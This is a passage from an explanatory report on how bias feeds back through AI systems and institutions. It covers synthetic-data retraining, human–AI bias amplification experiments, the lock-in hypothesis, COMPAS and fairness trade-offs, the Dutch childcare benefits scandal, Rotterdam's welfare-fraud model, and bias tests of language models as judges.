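In the seeded run, the gap rose from 13.18 to 20.37 percentage points by round four, while perplexity improved from 16.07 to 11.47. Proskurina and colleagues conclude that bias can grow silently, before the usual signs of model collapse appear. A developer who watched only perplexity would have missed the problem. But Proskurina and colleagues measured perplexity on each round's own training data, so the improvement may mean only that the model's writing had become more predictable. MMLU also fell from 42.14 to 32.08 by round five, a decline that a developer tracking that score would have noticed.

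The control run gives stronger evidence that synthetic text caused the bias. By round four, the model trained only on human text had lost almost as much general knowledge as the seeded model, probably because both had trained for so long on nothing but biographies. But the gap in the human-text model had narrowed slightly.

The few-shot run fits the paper's conclusion less well, since its gap peaked at 18.82 in round two and then returned to 13.45. By then, the model did no better than guessing on MMLU, and its accuracy at recognising professions had fallen from 80% to 72%. A model that gets worse at recognising everyone's profession may also distinguish less between men and women, so the narrower gap is not necessarily an improvement.

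The iterative runs are better evidence that bias can grow while a model remains about as capable. Their gaps peaked in round four, at 18.34 with seeded generation and 19.66 with few-shot generation, when MMLU was still above 39.

Some of these changes are probably noise. In the recursive seeded run, the model's advantage for male attorneys grew from 20 to 49 points, and its advantage for female nurses grew from 9 to 43, as expected if it was exaggerating stereotypes. But for people who worked as models, a 21-point advantage for women became a 24-point advantage for men between rounds four and five. On two other tests of stereotyping, one score doubled over the run, while the other ended slightly lower than it started.

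The experiment covered only gender bias in English biographies, and larger models may behave differently. It also discarded each round's synthetic text before the next, a practice Schaeffer and colleagues consider unrealistic. *Equilibrium Dynamics and Mitigation of Gender Bias in Synthetically Generated Data* (2025) provides some support, citing another experiment in which repeatedly continuing text increased bias by 15 to 30% over several generations.

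### How people absorb a model's bias

In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) tested whether people become more biased by working with a biased model. In their first experiment, 50 people each saw 100 sets of 12 faces for half a second per set, and judged whether the faces were on average more happy or more sad. Exactly half of the sets were more sad, but people chose "more sad" 53% of the time. The researchers trained an image-recognition network on these answers, and it chose "more sad" for 65% of new sets.

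The network amplified the bias because the answers it was trained on matched the truth only 63% of the time. When Glickman and Sharot trained it on correct labels with the same slight tilt towards "sad", its bias stayed at 3 points, but when they trained it on random labels with that tilt, it answered "more sad" every time. The result with random labels is another example of the threshold effect, in a case where nothing else predicts the label.

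Another 50 people then did the task, first alone and then with the network. In the second stage, they answered each of 300 sets, saw the network's answer and could change theirs. Glickman and Sharot focused mainly on the initial answers, which could show whether people had learned the bias instead of just deferring to the network. People chose "more sad" 49.9% of the time when working alone. In their initial answers with the network, this rose to 56.3% on average and 61.4% in the last 50 sets.

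There was no significant increase when people took the place of the network. The researchers also misled two groups about the source of the answers, to separate the effect of the answers themselves from the effect of believing they came from an AI. The table gives the share of answers people changed when the other party disagreed.

| | Told it was an AI | Told it was a person |
|---|---|---|
| Answers came from the network | 32.7% | 16.8% |
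| Answers came from people | 31.8% | 11.3% |

People deferred at least about twice as often when they thought they were dealing with an AI. Both misled groups became more biased over time, though less than the group that knowingly worked with the network. So the network's more consistent bias and people's respect for AI both seem to have contributed.

Glickman and Sharot also tested a social stereotype. The image generator Stable Diffusion produced white men 85% of the time when prompted for pictures of financial managers. The researchers showed 100 people six faces at a time, a man and a woman from each of three groups (white, Asian and Black), and asked who was most likely to be a financial manager. People picked the white man 32.4% of the time before seeing the generated pictures and 38.2% afterwards. A control group that saw abstract patterns instead showed no significant change.

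People also learn from accurate models. In a task where people estimated the direction of moving dots, working with an accurate algorithm reduced their average error from 15.0 to 13.5 points. They reported that it had influenced them more than a biased algorithm did, although the measured influence was about equal. This suggests that people are poor at noticing when a model is making their judgments worse.

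These experiments do not show how long the effects last. The researchers also did not complete the loop by training a new network on the answers of people the first one had influenced. Deferring to an AI is reasonable after seeing 12 faces for half a second, but people may be much less willing to do so on a moral question about which they already have firm views.

### The lock-in hypothesis

If such a loop repeats many times, it might affect a whole society. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) suggests that chatbots learn people's beliefs, repeat them back with an air of authority, and then learn them again from people who have become more confident. Eventually a population could settle on a false or harmful belief and keep it despite contrary evidence, a state called lock-in. If the hypothesis is right, the loop could cause stagnation as well as preserve bias.

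They support the idea with a mathematical model in which one AI and N − 1 people estimate an unknown number, such as the effect of a policy. Each participant regularly takes a new measurement, which includes random error. Each has a *private belief*, the average of their own measurements, and an *aggregate belief*, which also reflects what they hear from others. Every belief has a *precision* (one divided by its variance), which represents the participant's confidence in it.

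The rule for combining beliefs is the correct one for independent sources: add up their precisions, and weight each estimate by its precision. Participants can discount what they hear, and a *trust matrix* records by how much. With an AI and three people, it looks like this:

| Listener | AI | Person 1 | Person 2 | Person 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 0 | λ₁ | λ₁ | λ₁ |
| Person 1 | λ₂ | 0 | 0 | 0 |
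| Person 2 | λ₂ | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Person 3 | λ₂ | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Here λ₁ (lambda) is the AI's trust in each person and λ₂ is each person's trust in the AI. A value of 1 means that the listener accepts the speaker's precision at face value, 0.1 means that the listener counts only a tenth of it, and 0 means that the listener ignores or never hears the speaker. The people in this version talk only to the AI. At each step,

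AI's precision = precision of its own evidence + λ₁ × (sum of the people's precisions)

each person's precision = precision of their own evidence + λ₂ × (AI's precision)

The AI and the people who use it are not independent sources. The AI's belief already includes what a person told it earlier, so when that person treats it as new evidence, they count the same evidence twice. The AI then takes in the person's inflated confidence, passes it on to everyone, and receives it back from them.

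Suppose one unit of precision starts with the AI. Each person receives λ₂ of it, and the AI then takes λ₁ × λ₂ back from each of the N − 1 people. After one round trip, the unit has become

(N − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂

If this quantity is less than 1, the echo fades. If it is more than 1, the echo grows exponentially, while the precision of genuine new evidence grows only in proportion to time. Qiu and colleagues prove that everyone's aggregate belief converges to the truth with probability 1 if the quantity is at most 1, and with probability zero if it is greater. In the second case, everyone becomes ever more certain of a wrong number. (The printed theorem uses the symbol for the private belief, but the proof concerns the aggregate belief, and a private average converges to the truth however much people trust the AI.) Early measurements go round the loop most often, so chance errors in them largely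 determine the final answer, much as early draws do in the urn model.

Qiu and colleagues argue that little trust is needed to cross this threshold. With 100 people (N = 101), lock-in occurs if λ₁ and λ₂ both exceed just 0.1. At 0.11 each, every round trip multiplies the echo by 100 × 0.11 × 0.11 = 1.21, so after 50 round trips, one unit of precision has become almost 14,000.

However, this depends on how the AI combines people's views. In the example, it adds up about a tenth of each person's confidence, so its confidence grows with the size of the crowd. If it instead gave each person a weight of 1/(N − 1), the round-trip factor would be λ₂, and lock-in would occur only if people trusted the AI's belief at more than face value. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that the condition for lock-in does not automatically hold in very large groups, because trust in each member tends to fall as a group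 grows. Nobody knows what values of λ₁ and λ₂ would describe a real chatbot with a billion users.

The people in the model also never become suspicious of the AI, even after many measurements, when each person's private average is close to the truth and far from what they believe overall. In reality, people can check facts, and AI systems can learn from sources other than human opinion. Qiu and colleagues list both as forces that might work against lock-in.

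### Simulated opinions

Qiu and colleagues ran a simulation to see whether something similar happens with opinions in ordinary language. It had 100 agents, all simulated by the language model GPT-4.1-Nano. The agents began with opinions from r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds. In each round, they consulted an "authority", simulated by the same model, which based its view on theirs. One of the four topics was whether Ruth Bader Ginsburg, a US Supreme Court justice, had failed her own ideals by not retiring after her second cancer diagnosis.

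Another model scored each opinion from 0 to 1, with opposite extremes at the two ends. On all four topics, the agents converged near 0.1 or 0.9. On Ginsburg, they started in two camps with an average near 0.5, and after 200 rounds almost all were close to 0.9. Eight runs gave similar results.

The researchers' instructions probably contributed to this result. The researchers told the agents that the authority had expertise in the topic and specified how much to trust it. They also required the agents to take an unambiguous stance and forbade them to call the issue complex, which would tend to push opinions away from the middle. Because the agents never received new evidence, the simulation shows that they converged but not whether evidence would have changed their minds, which is what distinguishes lock-in from ordinary agreement. Qiu and colleagues say they hope to add new evidence in future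 simulations.

### Evidence from real conversations

Qiu and colleagues also looked for signs of the loop in WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 over about a year. They used a language model to list the concepts in each conversation and arranged about 5.4 million of them in a tree, with specific concepts grouped under general ones. Their main analysis covered the 2.5% of concepts most closely related to morality, politics or religion. They measured diversity as

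1 − log(average of T ÷ S) ÷ log T

where T is the number of concepts in the whole tree and S is the number in the smallest branch that contains both of two randomly chosen concepts. The result is 1 if the concepts in people's messages are all unrelated and 0 if they are all identical.

If the hypothesis is right, diversity should fall over time. It did fall in messages to GPT-4, but it rose in messages to GPT-3.5, and both trends were statistically significant. People may have used the two models for different kinds of work, although Qiu and colleagues doubt that this explains such a large difference in moral and political concepts.

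They also predicted that diversity would start to fall faster whenever the site switched to a new version of a model, because the new version would have learned from more recent human data. A sudden change in the trend on that date would be hard to attribute to anything that changes gradually, such as the mix of users. On the main measure, the trend turned significantly downward at all three switches for which they had data. For one of these, the switch to a GPT-3.5 version from January 2024, the result did not appear consistently on other measures.

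The final analysis covered the most active 1% of users, to check that the drop in diversity did not come just from different people joining and leaving. It controlled for each user's identity, language, conversation length and other factors. More version changes went with lower diversity on all six measures, but only two of the results were statistically significant. The result for the main measure fell just short, with p = 0.07.

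*Doom Researching* (2026), which discusses how people seek information with AI, takes these results to show that the effect is detectable in existing data. That seems too strong, because the data shows drops in diversity around certain dates, but Qiu and colleagues write that they are not yet certain why. A new version of a model can differ from the old one in style, speed or how readily it discusses politics, and any of these could change what people ask about even if the model had learned nothing from its users.

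The diversity measure also tracks the concepts people mention, which may not reveal their opinions. Two users who argue opposite sides of the abortion debate could look very similar, and users who agree on everything would look diverse if they asked about different issues. A fall in this measure is therefore weak evidence that people's beliefs are converging, and even weaker evidence that those beliefs have become harder to change.

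The question is also unsettled for recommendation systems, which have been around longer. Some experiments have found that they trap users in echo chambers and others have not, and Qiu and colleagues note that systematic reviews have reached no firm conclusion.

Qiu and colleagues suggest a better test, in which a browser extension alters chatbots' answers for randomly chosen users. An AI company could run a larger version on its own service. Either test could show whether the chatbot changed people's views, though a short trial would not show whether the change lasted.

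Some experiments from 2026 suggest that mixing people with AI systems slows the loss of diversity. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) cites one in which participants repeatedly revised stories. AI-only groups lost diversity, while mixed groups kept a better balance between diversity and creativity. In another experiment, on how opinions spread, mixed groups ended up less polarised, though the evidence is preliminary. Simulations that use one language model to play every member of society, like the one with 100 agents, may therefore exaggerate how readily real populations converge.

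## Risk scores in courts and fraud flags in benefit offices

In courts and benefit offices, an official usually sees a risk score before making a decision, such as detaining a defendant or stopping a payment. The official can reject a biased score or bring their own prejudice to a sound one. Either way, the decision goes into files that a later model may learn from.

### From questionnaire to score

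COMPAS, a commercial tool from the American company Northpointe (now equivant), is the best-known example. In Broward County, Florida, most defendants answered a COMPAS questionnaire when they arrived at the jail. The software turned the answers into scores from 1 to 10, including one for the risk of recidivism, or committing another crime. Scores of 1 to 4 counted as low risk, 5 to 7 as medium and 8 to 10 as high. According to equivant's *Official Response to Science Advances*, the risk score uses only six inputs, and most of the 137 that critics have attributed to COMPAS measure a person's needs.

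Broward County used the score mainly to decide whom to release before trial. In *Machine Bias*, Angwin, Larson and colleagues (2016) reported for the nonprofit newsroom ProPublica that judges in nine states also received such assessments at sentencing. The team compared the scores of more than 7,000 people from 2013 and 2014 with what happened over the next two years. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* gives the results, counting medium and high scores together as "higher risk".

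| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| People in the analysis | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| Rearrested within two years | 51% | 39% |
| Scored higher risk, among those not rearrested | 45% | 23% |
| Scored low risk, among those rearrested | 28% | 48% |
| Rearrested, among those scored higher risk | 63% | 59% |

A Black defendant who did not reoffend was therefore almost twice as likely as a white one to have a score that counted against him. Differences in criminal history explain only part of this gap. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) adjusted for age, sex, number of prior offences and seriousness of the charge, and found that the odds of a false positive were 1.72 times as high for Black defendants.

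Northpointe "unequivocally rejects" the conclusion that its scores are racially biased, according to equivant's *Response to ProPublica*. Its defence rests on the last row of the table, which shows that a higher-risk score meant roughly the same chance of rearrest for both groups. Other researchers found that the scores were also calibrated by race. They were less well calibrated by sex. Among people with high scores, 61.2% of men but only 47.5% of women reoffended, so a judge who took the score at face value would have overestimated women's risk of reoffending. Northpointe sold a separate test for women, which Broward County did not use.

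### Why the two standards conflict

ProPublica and Northpointe were both right about the numbers. *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proved that a score can meet both kinds of standard only if the groups have the same rearrest rate or the score predicts perfectly.

The core of the argument takes a few lines. Treat each score as a probability. Let p be the share of a group who are rearrested, x the average score of those people, and y the average score of everyone else in the group. If the scores are calibrated, the group's average score has to equal p, so

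p = p × x + (1 − p) × y

which rearranges to

p ÷ (1 − p) = y ÷ (1 − x)

In these terms, ProPublica's complaint is that x and y differ between Black and white defendants. If x and y were the same in both groups, the right-hand side would be too, so p would have to be the same. The exception is a perfect score, where x = 1 and y = 0 and the division is undefined.

To illustrate the conflict, suppose there are two groups of 100 defendants each, and 50 people in group A and 30 in group B will be rearrested. In each group, a tool flags 60% of the people who will be rearrested, and 60% of the people it flags are rearrested.

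| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged and rearrested | 30 | 18 |
| Flagged but not rearrested | 20 | 12 |
| Not flagged but rearrested | 20 | 12 |
| Not flagged and not rearrested | 30 | 58 |
| False positive rate | 20 of 50 = 40% | 12 of 70 = 17% |

To raise group B's false positive rate to 40% without changing anything else, the tool would have to flag 28 of the 70 people who won't be rearrested. Only 18 of the 46 people flagged in group B (39%) would then be rearrested, so a judge would have reason to take a flag on someone in that group less seriously.

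The other way to close the gap is to flag fewer people in the group with more rearrests. Chouldechova calculates that if COMPAS had lowered the false positive rate for Black defendants to the rate for white defendants, while keeping flags equally reliable for both groups, it would have missed about 70% of the Black defendants who were rearrested, compared with the 28% it actually missed.

Kleinberg and colleagues note that their result holds however someone arrives at the scores, so a judge who estimates risk without the tool faces the same conflict. Which standard matters more depends largely on what a high score leads to. If it leads to jail, false positives are the obvious concern. Some American probation officers use a different score to decide who gets support, where a missed case may be worse for the person than a false alarm.

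### Rearrest is a doubtful label

All of these figures are based on rearrest, which is an imperfect measure of reoffending. ProPublica counted new arrests, including arrests for misdemeanours such as driving with an expired licence. Police can arrest the wrong person, and they never identify many offenders. Chouldechova cites FBI figures showing that American police solved 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes in 2015. Some of the people counted as false positives in Broward County may have reoffended without being caught.

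This matters most if police catch one group more often than another. Suppose 60 of 100 defendants in each of two groups commit another crime, and police arrest 70% of those offenders in group A and 50% in group B. The record will show 42 rearrests in A and 30 in B. A tool calibrated to this record will rate group A as more dangerous, although both groups reoffend at the same rate. Policing would then have created the different base rates that make the two fairness standards incompatible, and therefore the apparent need to choose between them.

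Nobody knows how much of the 12-point difference in Broward County arose this way. The distortion is probably smaller for serious violence, which victims tend to report, than for drug possession, which officers find mainly by searching. But COMPAS predicted violence poorly. Only 20% of the people it marked as likely to commit a violent crime were arrested for one within two years.

### The case for using an algorithm on bail

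Critics of risk scores also have to consider how judges decide without them. In *Racial Bias in Bail Decisions*, Arnold, Dobbie and Yang used an outcome test to look for bias among judges in Miami and Philadelphia. If a judge holds everyone to the same standard, the riskiest white and Black defendants released should be about equally risky. If the judge is stricter with Black defendants, the riskiest Black defendants released will be less risky than the riskiest white defendants released.

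The two cities assign cases to bail judges almost at random, so researchers can study defendants whom a lenient judge would release and a strict one would hold. For white defendants in this group, release raised the chance of rearrest before the case ended by 24.6 percentage points. For Black defendants, the increase was 4.9 points, too small to distinguish from zero. Judges were apparently detaining Black defendants who posed less risk than the white defendants they released. If police also arrest Black people more readily for the same conduct, the true difference in risk is larger.

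Arnold and colleagues think inaccurate stereotypes explain the bias better than hostility does. The bias was greater among inexperienced part-time judges, and Black judges showed it too, though the estimates for judges of each race were very imprecise.

Bias reversal could lead a model trained on records from such judges to underestimate Black defendants' risk, though this may not happen if the judges relied on false stereotypes. Biased arrests would lead the model to overestimate their risk.

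Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) provide the strongest evidence for algorithms in this area in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*. They trained a model on New York City bail cases and simulated what would have happened if it had chosen whom to release. The model could have reduced crime by up to 24.7% with the same number of people in jail, or reduced the jail population by up to 41.9% without increasing crime. "Crime" mostly means failing to appear in court, the risk that judges were supposed to consider under New York law. Courts record missed hearings whether or not police are watching. The model did not use race, and it could have reduced racial disparities at the same time, according to Arnold and colleagues' summary of the results.

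The main difficulty is selective labels, meaning that nobody knows what jailed defendants would have done if released. The researchers partly avoided this problem by starting with defendants whom the most lenient judges had released, since those defendants' behaviour was on record. They then simulated jailing the ones the model rated riskiest until the release rate matched that of stricter judges, and compared the results. The headline figures cover every defendant, so they required further assumptions about those in jail. They also depend on the assumption that judges would follow the model's recommendations.

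### What judges did with real scores

Judges might rely on a score too much or follow it too selectively. *Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a computer's recommendation even when other information suggests it is wrong. Glickman and Sharot's experiments found something similar. When participants disagreed with what they believed was an AI, they changed their answers about a third of the time. *Selective override* means following the recommendation for some groups but not others, which can create a disparity even if the tool has none. If a tool recommends release for 100 Black and 100 white defendants, and judges detain 30 of the Black defendants and 20 of the white ones, the ten-point gap comes entirely from the overrides.

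In the early 2000s, Virginia introduced a risk score for people convicted of nonviolent felonies, to help judges divert those least likely to reoffend from prison. Stevenson and Doleac, in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (2019), found that judges responded to the scores by giving longer sentences to people with high scores and shorter ones to people with low scores. But neither incarceration nor reoffending fell detectably in the state. One reason is that judges often showed leniency to young defendants, whom the tool rated as high risk because of their age. In overriding the tool, judges followed an old principle that young people are less to blame for what they do, which the tool did not take into account. Racial disparities did not grow statewide, but they grew in the courts that seemed to use the scores most.

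A 2011 Kentucky law required judges to consider a risk score when setting bail and made release without cash bail the default for defendants with low or moderate scores. *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score* (Albright, 2019) found that judges overrode this default more often for Black defendants with moderate scores than for similar white defendants. A model later trained on these records to predict bail decisions would also learn from those overrides.

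The Virginia and Kentucky results show that better predictions may produce little benefit when judges are free to use them as they like. They don't show that the New York simulation was wrong about prediction. Requiring judges to follow the score strictly is not obviously the answer, because the Virginia judges who spared young defendants may have had good reasons.

Detention also affects later scores. Dobbie, Goldin and Yang (2018) found that people held before trial in the same two cities are more likely to be convicted, mainly because more of them plead guilty. The conviction then counts as a prior offence the next time a court assesses the person. So a score that was too high can make the next one higher, even if nobody retrains the model.

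### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax office wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud over more than a decade, according to DutchNews.nl (2024). The office stopped their benefits and demanded large repayments, which led to severe debt and divorces, and some parents lost custody of their children. The broadcaster RTL revealed the affair in 2018.

NL Times' *Government takes on €887 million debts from parents with child benefit* (2024) attributes the Dutch childcare benefits scandal to an algorithm for finding cheats. The algorithm was a risk classification model that learned from earlier examples of correct and incorrect claims. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) describes how it scored applications and sent the riskiest to officials, who weren't told why a family had a high score. One input was whether the applicant had Dutch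 nationality. In 2020 the Dutch data protection authority found that the tax office's use of nationality was unlawful and discriminatory, and later fined the office €2.75 million.

The algorithm selected whom to check, but a check was ruinous because of rules that people had written. Under the tax office's reading of the law, a family that couldn't prove it had paid a small part of its own childcare costs could have to repay the whole year's benefit. Officials also investigated suspect childcare agencies and treated their clients as suspects in bulk, without using a score. A parliamentary inquiry concluded in December 2020 that the affair had violated basic principles of the rule of law, and it blamed ministers, parliament and the courts as well as the tax office. The government resigned the following month.

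The test for redress also concentrates on what officials did. Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2026), a letter from the finance ministry to parliament, lists five signs that officials treated a parent with prejudice:

- They stopped the benefit without an individual assessment.
- They demanded too wide a range of documents.
- They ran a "zero tolerance" investigation.
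- They noticed that information was missing and didn't ask for it.
- They refused or cut the benefit over the slightest irregularity.

An official could have done any of these to a family chosen by lottery, so the number of victims is not the same as the number of people the model flagged. A perfectly fair model might have spread the harm more evenly, but it would have left the harsh rules in place.

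### Redress in 2026

By the end of 2025, 69,577 people had applied for redress and the state had recognised 43,753 as victims, according to Ministerie van Financiën's *Voortgangsrapportage hersteloperatie toeslagen* (2026). Each recognised victim is entitled to at least €30,000, and the average award was €40,418. In 2021 the government expected about 95,000 children to qualify for their own payments, according to NL Times' *Children hurt in tax office benefits scandal will get compensation* (2021).

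Parents whose losses were greater can claim more. More than 20,000 had by June 2026, and the ministry expects about 26,000 in total. It wants to finish compensating everyone by the end of 2027, but the foundation that most parents choose was settling about 300 claims a month in September and needs to settle at least 675, according to Dagblad010's *Vertraging dreigt bij toeslagenherstel, Palmen grijpt weer in* (2026). By October the state was expected to miss the deadline, and Dagblad010's *Geïrriteerde Kamer wil concrete actie sneller toeslagenherstel* (2026) puts the cost of a year's delay at about €200 million. EenVandaag's *Woede bij ouders en kinderen toeslagenaffaire* (2026) reported in September that the state had not begun its promised reassessment of the cases in which children were taken into care, and did not plan to for now.

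Who the victims were is now also in dispute. NL Times' *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say* (2026) summarises a June 2026 report in the newspaper NRC that at least 20,000 of the compensated parents were not really victims. According to NRC, the state had recognised many parents because it assumed that the tax office had stopped their benefits without first writing to them. Records of the letters did exist, and government auditors found them accurate, but the state secretaries (junior ministers) in charge of redress had blocked officials from using them. The ministry calls NRC's account incorrect and incomplete, saying the records show only that a standard letter went out, not whether a parent answered or what officials did with the answer.

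The ministry has ruled out reassessing everyone because it promised parents certainty and fears further delay. That may well be fair to the parents, but it means the old files will never yield a reliable list of who was wrongly accused. Anyone who wanted to train or test a better fraud model on those years would need that list.

### Rotterdam's welfare-fraud model

From 2017 to 2021, Rotterdam used a machine-learning model to score about 30,000 welfare recipients a year, and called in some of those with the highest scores for investigation. Reporters from Lighthouse Reports and WIRED obtained the model and described it in *Inside the Suspicion Machine* (2023). The model had 315 inputs, some of which recorded caseworkers' impressions of a person. It was trained on 12,707 earlier investigations, each labelled by whether investigators had found a breach of the rules, which could be an honest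 mistake.

By changing one input at a time, the reporters found that being a woman, having children or speaking poor Dutch could raise a person's score. Nobody at the city had written a rule to suspect mothers or immigrants. The model had found these patterns in the old investigations, where they could reflect real differences in errors, past choices about whom to investigate, or chance. Its predictions were also only slightly better than guessing. The city's decision to investigate people with high scores was a written policy, as were the benefit rules and the penalties. Rotterdam suspended the model in 2021 after criticism from the city's own audit office. (Amsterdam later tried to build a fairer one.)

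A fraud model gets some feedback that a lender's model lacks, because the benefit office investigates the people the model flags and can record that they did nothing wrong. Mistaken flags should then become less common over time, although fraud by people the model doesn't flag goes unnoticed. But the feedback corrects mistakes only if the investigations are sound. Under rules like those in the childcare scandal, an investigator who finds one missing receipt records a breach, and the flag appears to have been correct.

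### Why appeals often fail to correct the model

An appeal to correct such a record can change a model, but cases drop out at each step. The person has to appeal and win, the agency has to correct the label in its training data, and someone has to retrain the model.

The Dutch redress scheme provides figures for the first two steps, though they concern decisions about compensation, not the original accusations of fraud. In recent quarters, 17 or 18% of parents objected to the outcome of their full assessment. Where an objection ended in a formal decision, the parent won completely in 21% of cases and partly in 16%. If a fraud model's training data contained 1,000 false accusations, and people contested and overturned them at the same rates, about 180 people would appeal and 67 would win at least in part, leaving more than 930 false labels in the data. Falsely accused people might win more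 often, but they would probably have less help than parents in the redress scheme, who are offered a personal caseworker and free legal aid.

The scheme also shows how many cases an automatic second review can find. Each applicant had a quick check and then, unless they declined it, a full assessment with time to give their own account. The full assessment recognised about 14,740 parents whom the quick check had not. Parents made only 2,827 objections to the quick check, partly because they knew a full assessment was coming and had less reason to object. Even so, an agency that had relied on objections alone would have missed most of these cases.

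To win, a parent also needs a court willing to recognize the problem. The Council of State, the highest Dutch court for benefit cases, accepted the all-or-nothing repayment rule until October 2019. Until then, a parent could appeal and lose, leaving a judgment in the file that confirmed the debt and would look like an especially reliable label in a model's training data.

Even a successful challenge may leave no record that the first decision was wrong. Nearly half of the completed objections in the redress scheme ended without a decision, often because the parent and the agency signed a settlement instead. A settlement can be the best result for the parent, but it doesn't establish whether the first decision was wrong. If a benefit office settled fraud disputes in the same way, its database might well keep the original finding. This is an inference from how settlements work, because the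 Dutch figures don't show whether any correction reached a model.

American risk scores are harder to correct through appeals, because defendants can appeal only the bail decision or the sentence. In 2016 Eric Loomis challenged his sentence in the Wisconsin Supreme Court, partly because Northpointe kept the formula for its COMPAS risk score secret. He lost, although the court required future reports to judges to include written warnings about the tool's limits. If he had won, he might have received a new sentence, but COMPAS could not have used it as a training label because the tool predicts rearrest.

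The corrections that do get through may also be unevenly distributed. People who speak the language well, or can find a lawyer, are probably more likely to appeal. If appeals overturned 40% of one group's false accusations and 5% of another's, and every correction reached the training data, the retrained model would rate the second group as more dishonest, relative to the first, than it did before. There is no direct evidence of this in the Dutch cases, but an agency that retrains on the results of appeals would need to check for it.

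## Language models as judges and as judges' assistants

A risk score gives a judge a single number, whereas a language model can summarise the evidence, look up the law and draft the judgment. The model can therefore influence a decision at more points and in ways that are harder to spot. Courts have mostly adopted these models as assistants, but researchers have also asked them to decide whole cases. This makes it possible to measure the models' bias directly and sometimes to compare it with that of human judges.

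### What courts use and what they forbid

Judges in England and Wales have had access to Microsoft's Copilot Chat since April 2025. *Artificial intelligence & justice* (Sargeant, 2026), a University of Cambridge review commissioned by the Nuffield Foundation, describes some of the uses. Lord Justice Birss, the lead judge for AI, has said that judges use AI to transcribe speech, search their files, find inconsistencies in draft judgments and catch details that could identify someone in an anonymised judgment. In September 2025 a tax tribunal judge became the first in England and Wales to confirm in a reported decision that they had used Copilot. Copilot summarised the parties' documents, and the judge made all the evaluative judgments personally. Scotland's courts service has ruled out AI for judicial decisions for now.

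Sargeant counted 45 AI tools in or close to the British justice system, 27 of them already in use. In the policy brief that accompanies the review, Sargeant reports that only seven of the 45 have a publicly available evaluation. The other 38 may have been tested privately. Sargeant found no British study of what happened to people whose cases an AI tool helped to process, and no evaluation of whether human oversight of these tools works in practice.

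Indian courts use AI to transcribe hearings and record witnesses' testimony, and judges are trying it for legal research and translation, according to Global Voices' *When the judge meets the algorithm* (2025). In June 2026, the Supreme Court of India released a preliminary draft of its *Regulations for Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Courts, 2026* for comment. The Pioneer's *SC releases draft regulations on use of AI in courts* (2026) reports that the draft allows AI for scheduling and case management but forbids its use to reach judgments, set sentences or decide whether a witness is credible. Courts would have to audit their tools at least once a year, according to Deccan Chronicle's *AI Can Assist, Not Decide Cases, Says SC Draft Rules* (2026). The rules would take effect only when the Chief Justice of India, or the chief justice of each High Court, sets a date, according to Conventus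 Law. In late November 2026, the Hindi newspaper Jagran still described them as a draft.

China's Supreme People's Court issued an opinion in December 2022 that encourages courts to use AI but does not let it replace judges in deciding cases. AI has a somewhat larger role in arbitration, in which the parties pay a private decision-maker. In November 2025 the American Arbitration Association introduced an AI arbitrator for construction disputes argued entirely in writing. The AI drafts the award, and a human arbitrator reviews the draft before it takes effect.

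Most of these rules concern who makes the final decision and do less about what the judge reads beforehand. If a model's summary leaves out evidence in a defendant's favour, a judge who relies on the summary can follow every rule and still reach a biased decision, and automation bias makes this more likely. The experiments below did not include a human judge, so they show which biases a model might bring to a case but not how many would remain after a judge's review.

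### Changing one fact in a Chinese judgment

The mock trials that revealed dialect prejudice gave models only a short text by the defendant. In *LLMs on Trial*, Hu, Xue and colleagues (2025) used the facts of real criminal cases. They took 1,100 Chinese judgments from a collection that legal experts had annotated and changed one stated fact at a time, such as the defendant's sex. Everything else stayed the same, so any systematic difference in the sentence had to come from that change.

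They did this for 65 attributes with 161 possible values in total, which gives a dataset of 1,100 × 161 = 177,100 versions, called JudiFair. Some attributes describe the defendant, the victim or the crime. Others describe the procedure, such as the judge's age, the level of the court or whether it broadcast the trial online. The researchers left out cases in which the law makes an attribute relevant, as a defendant's occupation can be in a bribery case. They gave the model each version in a separate query so that it couldn't compare them.

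The 16 models had to choose a sentence. For each attribute, Hu and colleagues then estimated

ln(sentence in months + 1) = baseline for that judgment + effect of the changed attribute + random error

Each judgment has its own baseline, so the estimate compares versions of the same case, and the seriousness of the crime cannot distort it. An effect of −0.05 for female defendants would mean that women got sentences about 5% shorter than men for the same acts.

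The main analysis covered 15 models with their randomness setting at zero. On average, changing an attribute that should not matter changed the sentence in more than 15% of judgments. These changes could go in either direction, so they don't by themselves show bias. Hu and colleagues tested for bias by making 96 comparisons per model and counting the statistically significant effects. At a 10% significance threshold, chance alone would produce about ten such effects. In 14 of the 15 models, the count was too high to plausibly be due to chance.

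They also checked whether a model's sentences were further from the real ones for some groups than for others. A model can be biased even if its errors are the same size for every group. If the real sentence is 150 months for everyone, a model that gives men 100 months and women 200 is biased against women, but it is off by 50 months for both. Fourteen of the 15 models had significantly unequal errors.

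Personal characteristics influenced the models more than other facts did. The defendant's wealth had a significant effect in 10 of 13 models, while the victim's age had one in only a single model. The level of the court was also among the most influential attributes. Higher courts usually handle more serious crimes, so a model could have learned to associate higher courts with long sentences and applied that association even when the facts of the case had not changed.

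When the defendant's sex affected the sentence, women generally got shorter ones. Household registration, when it had an effect, tended to mean longer sentences for people registered in rural areas than for those registered in cities. Earlier studies had found similar patterns in human decisions. But JudiFair can't show whether the models were more biased than Chinese judges, because no judge sentenced the altered versions.

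The models were also bad at sentencing. Their sentences differed from the real ones by 65 months on average, and the average error was 219% of the real sentence. An underestimate can be off by at most 100%, so many of their sentences must have been far too long. Newer and larger models were no fairer, and neither American nor Chinese ones had an advantage. However, most of the models were small or medium-sized and did not reason step by step before answering.

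### Do these biases come from court records?

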